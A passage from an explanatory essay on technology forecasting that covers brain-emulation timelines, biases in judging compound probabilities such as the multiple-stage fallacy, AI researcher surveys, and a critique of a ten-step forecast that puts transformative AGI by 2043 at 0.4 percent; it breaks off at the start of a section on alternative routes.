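Neuroscience has the least certain path. To set a model's parameters, researchers want recordings of what each neuron does, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. In a worm with about 300 neurons, the record is roughly half of them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Researchers would instead have to infer each neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules, and they don't yet know how. Sandberg's wide distribution for neuroscience still looks reasonable.

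The latest estimates fall in the same broad period as Sandberg's. Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation "likely a few decades away" and emulations of flies and zebrafish three to eight years away. The 2026 post gives the mid-2040s at the earliest, if AGI doesn't come first.

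This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates probably share errors. One of the report's authors works at the Allen Institute, and the post relies mainly on the report and quotes Schons's dates. The estimates also concern a somewhat different milestone from Sandberg's. Schons expects the first emulation to combine data from many brains, whereas in Sandberg's model researchers scan and reproduce a single brain, which is probably harder.

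AI could change all three dates at once. Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole process by much, because faster computing can't remove the time needed to prepare and image tissue. The 2026 post predicts that AGI will arrive before emulation, probably within 5 to 10 years, and that a human emulation could follow within several years. Sandberg's model draws the hardware date independently of the other two, so none of its runs include a single breakthrough that brings all three forward. If such a breakthrough is likely, the forecast date is too late.

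## How people judge a list of requirements

Sandberg guessed a distribution for each requirement and had a computer combine them. Many forecasters combine the requirements in their heads, and experiments suggest that this makes them too optimistic. Others write down a probability for each requirement and multiply the probabilities, which critics say makes them too pessimistic.

### Bets on compound events

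Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a bet on one simple event and a bet on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, used the results to explain misplaced confidence in plans. To win, a player had to draw red marbles from a bag, putting the marble back after each draw:

| Bet | Share of red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
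|---|---|---|
| Red on a single draw | 50% | 50% |
| Red on all seven draws | 90% | 48% |
| Red on at least one of seven draws | 10% | 52% |

Most people chose the less likely bet both times. They preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven draws.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to *anchoring*, in which people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. Someone who starts from the 90 percent chance of drawing one red marble doesn't come down far enough for seven. People make the opposite mistake with OR gates, starting from 10 percent and not going up far enough, which the section "Several routes, and forecasts that mix routes with requirements" covers. Tversky and Kahneman found similar behavior in arithmetic when they gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The correct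 answer is 40,320, but the median guess was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8.

People who overestimate the probability that a technology will arrive by a given year will forecast too early a date. In the running example, each requirement has a 50 percent chance of being met by 2040, and there is a 25 percent chance that both will be. Suppose someone adjusts only halfway from the first figure to the second, and does the same for every other year. That person gives the machine a 37.5 percent chance by 2040 and a 50 percent chance by about 2042, which is two years too early. Tversky and Kahneman drew the same conclusion about ordinary projects, where a plan may be unlikely to succeed on time even though each step is very likely to succeed.

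The bets are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size, because a person needs to overrate a 48 percent chance by only slightly more than two points to prefer it to a 50 percent chance. The draws were also independent, whereas correlation between the software and hardware dates raises the true chance of having both, so a forecaster who adjusts too little may be nearly right by accident.

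### Listing the parts of a task

People also underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. *Backward planning*, a study of time predictions, cites experiments that found this *planning fallacy* in personal, academic and work-related tasks. One possible cause is that people forget some of the steps, in which case listing the steps before estimating should help.

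Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004 by asking people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, reports that people who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates overall, and these estimates were also more accurate. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* summarizes the 2004 experiments as showing that breaking a task into steps lengthens estimates and reduces the planning fallacy.

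Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts the list contains. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. Students who read about italics and boldface, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students who read no list. Those who read about special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, gave the longest estimates, although the difference from the group with no list wasn't statistically significant.

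In another experiment, 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. Those who read about taking off their jogging clothes, the first step, estimated that getting ready would take longer than did those who read about putting on the clothes they had chosen, the last step. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people picture the steps after the mentioned one in more detail than the steps before it. The students who read about the last step listed as many activities as the others but allotted less time to each. In a third study, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

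All these tasks were imaginary, so the longer estimates weren't necessarily better. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, ran an online experiment with to-do lists and couldn't show that breaking them down reduced estimation error. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that listing steps lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance, but had not yet tested whether it makes them more accurate. Technology forecasters' uncertainty comes largely from ignorance, such as not knowing whether a suitable algorithm exists, so listing steps may not lengthen their estimates.

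The effect of listing steps also depends on whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. Shopping for one more person makes the whole trip longer because the steps happen in sequence. Requirements in an AND gate run in parallel, so listing them will change a forecast much only if one of the forgotten ones is slow.

A forecaster can also read a list of requirements as a list of ways to miss a deadline. Psychologists have found that people often rate a broad category, such as death from disease, as more likely after reading some of its members. But Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment in which naming pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis lowered the estimated likelihood of death from disease, presumably because those three seemed unlikely causes. By analogy, a forecaster who lists ten requirements may become more pessimistic about the deadline if each looks like a plausible obstacle,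 and less pessimistic if they look easy.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Writing down a probability for each requirement and multiplying them avoids the mistake in the marble bets, but the result can still be far too low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains mathematics and AI theory, describes how someone can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, named the fallacy.

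The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination:

1. the free-for-all
2. heightened scrutiny
3. Iowa and New Hampshire
4. winnowing
5. delegate accumulation
6. the endgame

Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each of six stages. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives 1.6 percent, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2 percent.

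By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction market prices implied 75 percent. Trump won the nomination.

A single surprise can't refute a 2 percent forecast, and Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in August. It criticizes the 25 percent. Once Trump had won four stages that Silver thought doubtful, Silver's picture of the race was probably wrong, and the last two stages should have looked easier. The difference between 25 and 75 percent is large, although the market price isn't a perfect test of this, since by March traders also knew how Trump had won and which rivals were left.

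When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several requirements, each probability has to assume that the earlier requirements were met. Suppose a machine has six requirements, and funding for the field is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each requirement has a 90 percent chance of being ready by 2040 if funding is strong, and a 10 percent chance if it is weak. A forecaster who considers any one requirement alone will correctly give it a 50 percent chance, but multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent, which is far too low.

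The true chance of meeting all six requirements is 27 percent. If the first is ready, funding is probably strong, so the second has an 82 percent chance. If both are ready, the third has an 89 percent chance, and each later one has about 90 percent as the list is completed in order. Once four are ready, the chance of getting the last two is 81 percent, but a forecaster who still enters 50 percent for each would estimate 25 percent.

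Arbital adds that knowing the rule may not be enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

**Timid probabilities.** People tend to avoid numbers close to 0 or 100 percent. A single cautious estimate does little harm, but the caution compounds:

| Chance given to each stage | 2 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
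| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

With ten stages, a forecaster who gives each stage 90 percent ends up with about 35 percent overall. An overall chance of 50 percent requires an average of about 93 percent per stage. According to Arbital, people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of guessing too low, because they have learned to distrust numbers that high.

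Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group named values that they thought the true figure had only a 10 percent chance of lying beyond. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the odds against the true figure lying beyond them. If the two groups had agreed, the second group's median odds would have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1.

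When Tversky and Kahneman checked the answers, the first group was overconfident, because events it had put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average of 34 percent to events that happened 26 percent of the time. Whether people are too cautious therefore depends partly on how the question is asked. A forecaster who fixes a deadline and then asks how likely each requirement is to be met by that date is in the same position as the second group.

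**Optional stages.** Some listed stages may turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the party convention fight, which Silver had listed as the sixth, never took place. Suppose a machine has ten independent requirements, each with an 80 percent chance of being met, and each unmet requirement has an even chance of proving unnecessary. Each requirement then has a 90 percent chance of not blocking the machine, and the overall chance of success rises from 11 to 35 percent. Better software that makes up for weak hardware has the same effect.

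Arbital also warns that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. This is hard to detect from the list alone, because most large stages can be divided further. Dividing a stage doesn't change the estimate if the new probabilities multiply to the old one. But if a forecaster splits a 90 percent stage into three and gives each part 90 percent, the stage's probability drops to 73 percent without any new evidence.

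### From a low probability to a late date

These errors affect the probability a forecaster gives for a deadline, which can affect the estimated date too. The median date is when the probability of arrival reaches one half, so if a forecaster's probabilities are too low for every year, the median is too late.

Underestimating each requirement's chance of being ready affects the estimated date less than the drop in the overall probability suggests. Suppose a machine has ten independent requirements, each uncertain by 8 years. If each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by 2040, the machine has an 11 percent chance by then and a median date of about 2045. If each has a 90 percent chance, the machine has a 35 percent chance by 2040 and a median date of about 2042. A forecaster who says 80 percent when 90 is right underestimates the machine's chance by two-thirds, but estimates a date only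 three and a half years too late. Doubling the uncertainty about each requirement doubles the error in the date to seven years.

A forecaster who publishes only "11 percent by 2040" leaves readers to guess the date. The remaining 89 percent may include both the chance that the machine arrives later, say in 2046, and the chance that it never arrives.

### The case for multiplying

Multiplying stages isn't a mistake in itself. For any four events, the *chain rule* of probability holds exactly:

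P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If the product is the wrong probability for all four events happening, at least one of the inputs is wrong. If the milestone can happen without all four, the product is not the probability the forecaster meant to estimate. Yudkowsky nevertheless advises avoiding the method altogether, arguing that even Silver couldn't use it safely.

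Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) as an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that every probability in it was conditional on the earlier stages. For example, he gave a low chance that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computing. He had also looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter.

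Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that people struggle to imagine several successes and fully absorb their implications, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. An early version of the cryonics estimate also had so many catch-all categories that unspecified "other" problems added up to a 75 percent chance of failure.

Kaufman's main evidence that the method works comes from business. To estimate how many visitors to its website will buy something, a company multiplies together the shares who go on from each page to the next. Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the final share directly. But the company measures each share among visitors who have reached that page, so its figures are already conditional. Someone forecasting a new technology has no such counts and has to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded.

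Writing out the stages also makes people think about steps they would otherwise skip, which Kaufman thinks protects against the planning fallacy. The experiments on listing give this some support. Neither side has a record of scored forecasts showing whether the method usually does more good than harm. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky gave only two examples, and he asked his own readers for more.

People who accept that there is a problem still disagree about its main cause. In his original post, as Kaufman quotes it, Yudkowsky put unconditioned probabilities first and said that missed alternatives didn't appear critical to Silver's error, though they often were in other cases. One argument for blaming unconditioned probabilities is that the outcome often requires most of the stages. Nobody can win a nomination without getting through the early contests, so there are few alternative routes for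 a forecaster to miss.

Either cause can make the estimated chance much too low. In the six-requirement example, allowing for the shared effect of funding raises the chance from 1.6 to 27 percent. If the requirements are independent but each missing one has an even chance of proving unnecessary, the chance is 18 percent. Missed alternatives probably matter more for machines whose software and hardware can substitute for each other than they did in an election.

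The two errors also need different corrections. To correct for correlation, a forecaster can suppose that all but the last two stages have succeeded and ask what odds would then seem fair, as the markets in effect did in March 2016. This doesn't help with alternatives, which require the forecaster to imagine reaching the milestone without one of its listed stages. Both questions also apply to the forecast in the section "A ten-step forecast of transformative AI by 2043".

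### Every task or every occupation

AI researchers give very different dates for what looks like the same milestone, depending on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023.

Some respondents estimated when AI would reach *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when *full automation of labor* would arrive, "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

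Grace and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. These are the years in which the average reaches 50 percent, with the results of two earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order is odd because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the tasks that make up every occupation. Automating all occupations should therefore come no later than automating all tasks, or only slightly later if combining the tasks takes extra work.

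Different respondents can't easily explain the gap. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys explains, the organizers assigned people to questions at random. In the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they described the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers although the event was the same. The published version is more cautious. Grace and colleagues now say they don't know the cause, and mention three other possibilities:

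- Respondents may not see the two milestones as closely connected.
- Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Only the occupations question came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

The instruction about disruption could account for some of the 69-year difference. It could account for all of it only if respondents expected wars or other disasters to delay AI for a very long time in a large share of futures.

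The lead-in questions look more important. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Naming a late occupation draws attention to a slow and unusual part, as in the experiment where mentioning phonetic characters was associated with longer estimates. It also makes the AND gate explicit, because full automation requires every occupation to be automated.

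Even if the lead-in caused the gap, either date could be wrong. Respondents who read "every task" may have pictured a generally capable machine and overlooked that the date depends on the hardest task, as the marble bets would suggest, which would make 2047 too early. Or respondents who had just thought about the occupation hardest to automate may have given it too much weight, which would make 2116 too late. Asking about "every task" after similar questions about particular tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the lead-in, but not which date is closer to the truth.

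Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then extrapolated from their answers. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This somewhat favors the earlier date, though each projection covers only one area of AI, which may not be the slowest.

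The survey also bears on timid probabilities, because it asked about each milestone in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching it by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern, which also matches the experiment on air distances. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities for a fixed deadline is therefore using the question format that produced later dates in all three surveys.

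AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. This stops readers from quoting only the earlier date. But if only one of the questions produces a biased date, the combined forecast still contains part of that bias.

The 2023 dates are also old for such a fast-moving field. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The survey's lead-in questions covered four occupations, including AI researcher.

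Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer panel's median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The definition requires a system to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but on only 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The 90 percent threshold means the date doesn't depend on the last few tasks, and excluding physical work removes many of the jobs that might be automated last. In giving their dates, panelists assumed the milestone would happen before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, and including the other 20 percent would make the median date later.

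## A ten-step forecast of transformative AI by 2043

Two questions from the dispute over Silver's forecast also apply to a longer chain of probabilities about AI. Does each estimate assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and could AI reach the milestone without some of the steps? In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics, worked at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose panelists put the chance between about 10 and 45 percent.

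### What would count

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost every task of economic or strategic value, for about what a human worker costs or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this *transformative AGI* and set the limit at $25 per hour of work, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. About 90 percent of the world's workers earn less than that, so the limit is lenient.

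They also took the definition to mean that the systems must be working on a large scale by 2043. Their production estimates assume machines doing a tenth of the world's work.

Many remarkable systems would fail this test. An AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. Robots that could do most manual jobs wouldn't count either if they cost more than low-paid workers. Even AI that did half of all valuable work cheaply would fail.

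### The ten probabilities

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeed. The last column multiplies them in order.

| Step | Type | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent algorithms for transformative AGI | Software | 60% | 60% |
| Invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | Software | 40% | 24% |
| Bring inference costs below $25 an hour | Both | 16% | 3.8% |
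| Invent and scale cheap, capable robots | Hardware | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively scale production of chips and power | Hardware | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by human regulation | Sociopolitical | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | Sociopolitical | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | Sociopolitical | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | Sociopolitical | 90% | 0.42% |
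| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | Sociopolitical | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps alone have a combined probability of 1.1 percent. The five sociopolitical steps have a combined probability of 38 percent, so including them divides the total by less than three.

The 60 percent estimate for algorithms is based partly on researchers having expected AI to drive cars, replace radiologists and simulate a worm's nervous system sooner than it did. Each sociopolitical estimate combines the chance of an event with the chance that the event would delay AGI past the deadline. The forecast gives severe war a 40 percent chance, and such a war a 75 percent chance of causing that delay, which leaves a 70 percent chance of avoiding it.

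### Learning faster than people do

People take 20 to 30 years to become chemists or lawyers, and they learn largely by acting, seeing what happens and trying again. Each attempt builds on the one before, so a faster computer doesn't shorten the process much. An AI chef that refines its technique after every soufflé can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the necessary hardware to arrive only shortly before 2043. An AGI that then learned at a human pace would miss the deadline by decades. They described three ways it could learn faster: simulating the tasks, training on huge sets of recordings of people at work, and having many copies practice at once while updating a shared model. They gave these and any other methods a 40 percent chance of working for enough jobs in time, because many jobs are hard to simulate or record.

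### Inference below $25 an hour

*Inference* means running a model after training. The forecast bases its estimate of inference cost on the human brain, which it assumes performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, about 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. It also assumes that an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and could rent for $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would then cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, roughly 100,000 times too much.

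The savings could come from cheaper computing or from an AGI that needs less computing than a brain. The forecast gives a 50 percent chance to a tenfold improvement in the price of computing, 40 percent to a hundredfold one and 8 percent to anything larger. Its estimate of how much computing AGI would need is far less certain, with a 10 percent chance for each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations per second or less to 10²⁵ or more.

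Combining the two distributions gives 50 possible outcomes. Those clearly below $25 an hour have a combined probability of 16 percent. The forecast excludes outcomes at almost exactly $25, which have a probability of another 10 percent or so. That is defensible, since the $25 also has to cover training and robots, but it makes the step's estimate depend heavily on rounding to the nearest factor of ten.

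### Robots, chips and power

According to the paper, most work would need a robot body. If the body's share of the cost is $10 an hour and it lasts 20,000 hours, it can cost up to $200,000, which the paper considers plausible because Tesla was aiming for $20,000. Producing enough robots is the greater concern, since doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new ones a year. The paper puts the chance of having enough affordable robots by 2043 at 60 percent and invites readers who think robots are unnecessary to use 100 percent instead.

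For production, the forecast uses a hypothetical chip 100 times as cost-effective and energy-efficient as the H100. Running enough AGIs would still take between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Training them could take between 20,000 and 1 billion. In 2022 the world made about 2 million wafers of the most advanced kind.

They then gave equal weight to seven levels of need and estimated the chance of meeting each one:

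| Wafers needed | Power plants needed (1 gigawatt each) | Chance of having both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 1% |

The average is 46 percent. Production is almost certain to be sufficient at the low levels and almost certain to fall short at the high ones, so the 46 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs. The inference step also depends on that amount, so if AGI needs little computing, both steps become easy.

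### Steps that may be unnecessary

In public discussion of the paper, critics argued that some of the steps were unnecessary, especially the one requiring AI to learn faster than people. Language models already learn to write in less time than a child does. Once a system has learned a job, its owner can copy it, whereas every medical student has to learn medicine from the beginning. Thousands of copies can also practice at the same time.

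Sanders agreed that training time wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed. But if AGI arrived in 2038, developers would have only a few years to train it for nearly every job. Extra copies of an AI help less when feedback comes slowly from the real world. Sanders pointed out that self-driving systems had learned more slowly than teenagers despite billions of dollars of investment.

This is a good reason to expect some delay, but not a good reason to treat learning speed as a separate requirement, because whether slow learning matters depends on when the algorithms and hardware arrive. The paper's forecast for 2100, made with the same method, omits this step.

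Another objection was that better software can make up for weaker hardware. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent bell-curve quantities is above its average. Requiring every quantity to be above its own average gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is one half, because a high value of one can offset a low value of another.

Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional and that the paper already considered a wide range of computing needs. That range does allow for substitution within the inference and production steps. The algorithms step is harder to defend. Sanders defined it as having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Realistic amounts depend on the hardware, so an algorithm that needs too much computing could count as a failure in both the first step and the third.

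### Incomplete conditioning

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about Silver's mistake and said they had avoided it. Their 46 percent estimate for production, for example, is much higher than it would have been had they not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They also raised their estimate of the risk of war, because a country close to AGI might frighten its rivals.

Critics thought some of the estimates still took too little account of the earlier steps having succeeded. The chance of a depression is based on the historical rate of about one in 200 years, although AI in a world approaching AGI would already be doing a great deal of valuable work. The war estimate depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips were made. But by that step, the world has already scaled up chip production massively, and much of the new capacity might be elsewhere.

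Sanders called the point about Taiwan a great criticism and said the estimate might be based too closely on where factories are today. He replied to the points about depressions and production that AGI can't help build the chips needed to create it. He expected less capable AI to come first, but to speed up work at about the same rate as past improvements in computer tools.

Another criticism was that if the five technical steps have only a 1 percent chance of success by 2043, most successes would come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a later war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders explained that the derailments happen before AGI is cheap and widespread, in a world that would otherwise have reached that point by 2043. This makes the multiplication consistent, but it also means the technical probabilities assume a world without major disruptions, which the table doesn't make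 clear.

### Events that could speed AI up

The five sociopolitical steps can only lower the forecast's overall probability. A war over Taiwan might delay AGI by stopping chip production, but it might also start a race to build AGI, much as rivalry drove the space program. An investment boom is as conceivable as a depression. An expensive early AGI might make the scientific discoveries that lead to a cheap one.

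One critic supposed that each of these three accelerating events had a 5 percent chance of bringing about transformative AI by 2043 if it would otherwise miss that deadline. This raises the total probability from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Even a 1 percent chance for each event raises it to 3.3 percent.

Sanders conceded that the paper hadn't given explicit probabilities to such events and said it would be very reasonable to include them. The production estimates do allow for unusually fast growth, and the 5 percent figures may be too high. By the paper's estimates, most worlds that miss the deadline miss it by too much for one lucky event to make up the difference. But when the starting figure is 0.4 percent, leaving out even unlikely events that would make the deadline achievable can remove most of the probability.

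### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves everything else as published.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Remove the algorithms step | 0.67% |
| Remove the robots step | 0.67% |
| Remove the production step | 0.87% |
| Remove the learning step | 1.0% |
| Remove all five sociopolitical steps | 1.1% |
| Remove the inference step | 2.5% |
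| Give the five technical steps a correlation of 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Make the five technical steps perfectly correlated | 6.0% |
| Halve each technical step's chance of failure | 7.2% |
| Raise every technical step to 80% | 12% |

Raising the probabilities of all the technical steps together has the largest effect. Among single steps, inference cost matters most by a wide margin. If its probability stays at 16 percent and the sociopolitical steps don't change, the total can't exceed 6 percent even if the other four technical steps are certain. Removing the disputed learning step multiplies the forecast by two and a half, but only brings it to 1 percent.

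The correlation tests treat each technical probability as if it were estimated without conditioning on the other steps. A correlation of 0.5, which shared investment might produce, raises the overall probability almost eightfold, more than removing any single step does. But if the published probabilities are fully conditional, as the authors intended, they already include this effect, and adding it would count it twice. The conditioning looks partial, so a fair corrected estimate probably lies between the published figure and the 3.1 percent in the table.

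The probability of the inference step depends mainly on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. Sanders said that lowering this estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's 16 percent. Lowering it by five orders of magnitude, to about Cotra's figure, with the same wide uncertainty, would raise the step's probability to about 66 percent and the whole forecast to only 1.6 percent.

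In one of the paper's own tests, doubling every technical probability, with a limit of 100 percent, and removing the two steps about deliberate delay gives about 14 percent. The paper presents the need for such large changes as evidence that its conclusion is robust. That evidence would be stronger if errors in the ten inputs were unrelated, but someone who is too pessimistic about the pace of AI will probably be too pessimistic about several steps at once.

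### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The inference step needs a 100,000-fold reduction over 20 years, or about 1.8-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, that reduction would take four and a half years.

That comparison mixes two quantities. The cost of a given benchmark score is the price of something AI can already do, while the paper's starting cost is for a hypothetical machine that can do nearly all human work. Nobody knows how much computing the first such machine will need. A new model can make last year's abilities very cheap even if its own best work remains expensive. Benchmark prices also leave out the robots and the long stretches of work that many jobs involve.

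Even so, such a fast decline is evidence that the 16 percent is too low. The authors expected most of the savings to come from AI needing less computing than a brain. Rapid price declines suggest that the first system to reach a given ability usually uses far more computing than necessary. But the decline doesn't show how far the computing needed to do nearly all work will fall.

The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. According to the ten-step forecast, success would most likely require AI to need 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing than a brain. Even the lowest estimate in the collection, 1.5-fold a year, would add up to more than a 3,000-fold gain if it continued for 20 years. But the estimates are for training a model, not running it, and the starting point for a machine that can do nearly all work is still unknown.

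Some recent forecasts put the probability of having the necessary algorithms by 2043 far above the ten-step forecast's 60 percent. Lifland and colleagues think AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, but if this one is right, 16 years would remain for the other steps.

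However, AI research happens largely on computers, where feedback is often fast and cheap. The paper's doubts about learning concerned jobs where feedback is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's prediction that scientific work in the physical world will lag behind digital work is consistent with that reasoning, but doesn't necessarily support the 40 percent estimate.

The authors worried that investors wouldn't finance such large production projects in time. Spending has since grown very fast, as Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic show, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. That fits the paper's point that new chip factories take three to five years to build, so more money doesn't quickly produce many more chips.

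None of this evidence measures robots doing physical work. If it justifies probabilities of 90 percent for algorithms, 66 percent for inference cost and 70 percent for production, and the other steps stay unchanged, the total becomes 3.8 percent, more than nine times the published figure. The estimates of sociopolitical risk should then fall too, since the authors advised readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce them substantially.

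### The bar and the multiplication

Dropping the price limit, the robots and the mass production raises the forecast from 0.4 percent to 9 percent, about 23 times as high, using the paper's own numbers. Sanders said the authors would have given higher probabilities for a looser milestone, such as AGI as smart as people or AI that more than doubles the world's output. It is therefore a mistake to quote 0.4 percent as the chance of human-level AI by 2043.

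But the paper's bar for transformative AI explains little of its disagreement with the contest's panelists, who gave 10 to 45 percent for the same written definition. The main requirement the paper added to that definition was large-scale deployment, and removing the production step raises the total only to 0.87 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the paper's estimates for the remaining steps and from events it left out.

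Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeated the calculation for 2100 to show that multiplication doesn't force a low answer, and got 41 percent. They raised the probability of the inference cost step to 75 percent and the production step to 99 percent, and dropped the learning step. The result shows that the method can produce a high number when the inputs are high, but it doesn't test whether the 2043 inputs were properly conditional, because the longer deadline makes most of the steps easy anyway.

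A 41 percent chance by 2100 means that the median falls after 2100, or that there is no median because AGI may never meet the definition. Partial conditioning, fixed thresholds and one-sided derailments all push the median later. The 0.4 percent is probably several times too low even for the paper's own milestone, mainly because of the inference estimate and the way the technical steps depend on one another. A percentage in the low single digits would still be reasonable for someone who doubts that cheap robots can do most of the world's physical work by 2043.

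## Several routes, and forecasts that mix routes with requirements

The ten-step forecast multiplied probabilities along a single route. When a milestone has several possible routes, it is reached as soon as the first one succeeds, and estimation noise makes the forecast too early instead of too late. Suppose two laboratories are building the whole machine to different designs, both will be ready in 2040, and each estimate has 8 years of noise. The forecast uses the earlier estimate, which is more likely to be one that erred early, so it averages 2035.5, which is 4.5 years too early. The average error grows to 6.8 years with three such routes and 9.3 years with five.

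The other results for AND gates also reverse for OR gates. If the designs will be ready 20 years apart, the early bias falls to about 0.2 years. A single-date forecast of an OR gate is too late. For example, if the best guess for each of two designs is 2040, and the true dates average 2040 but vary by 8 years, the first machine arrives in 2035.5 on average, but the forecaster answers 2040.

### Overrated alternatives

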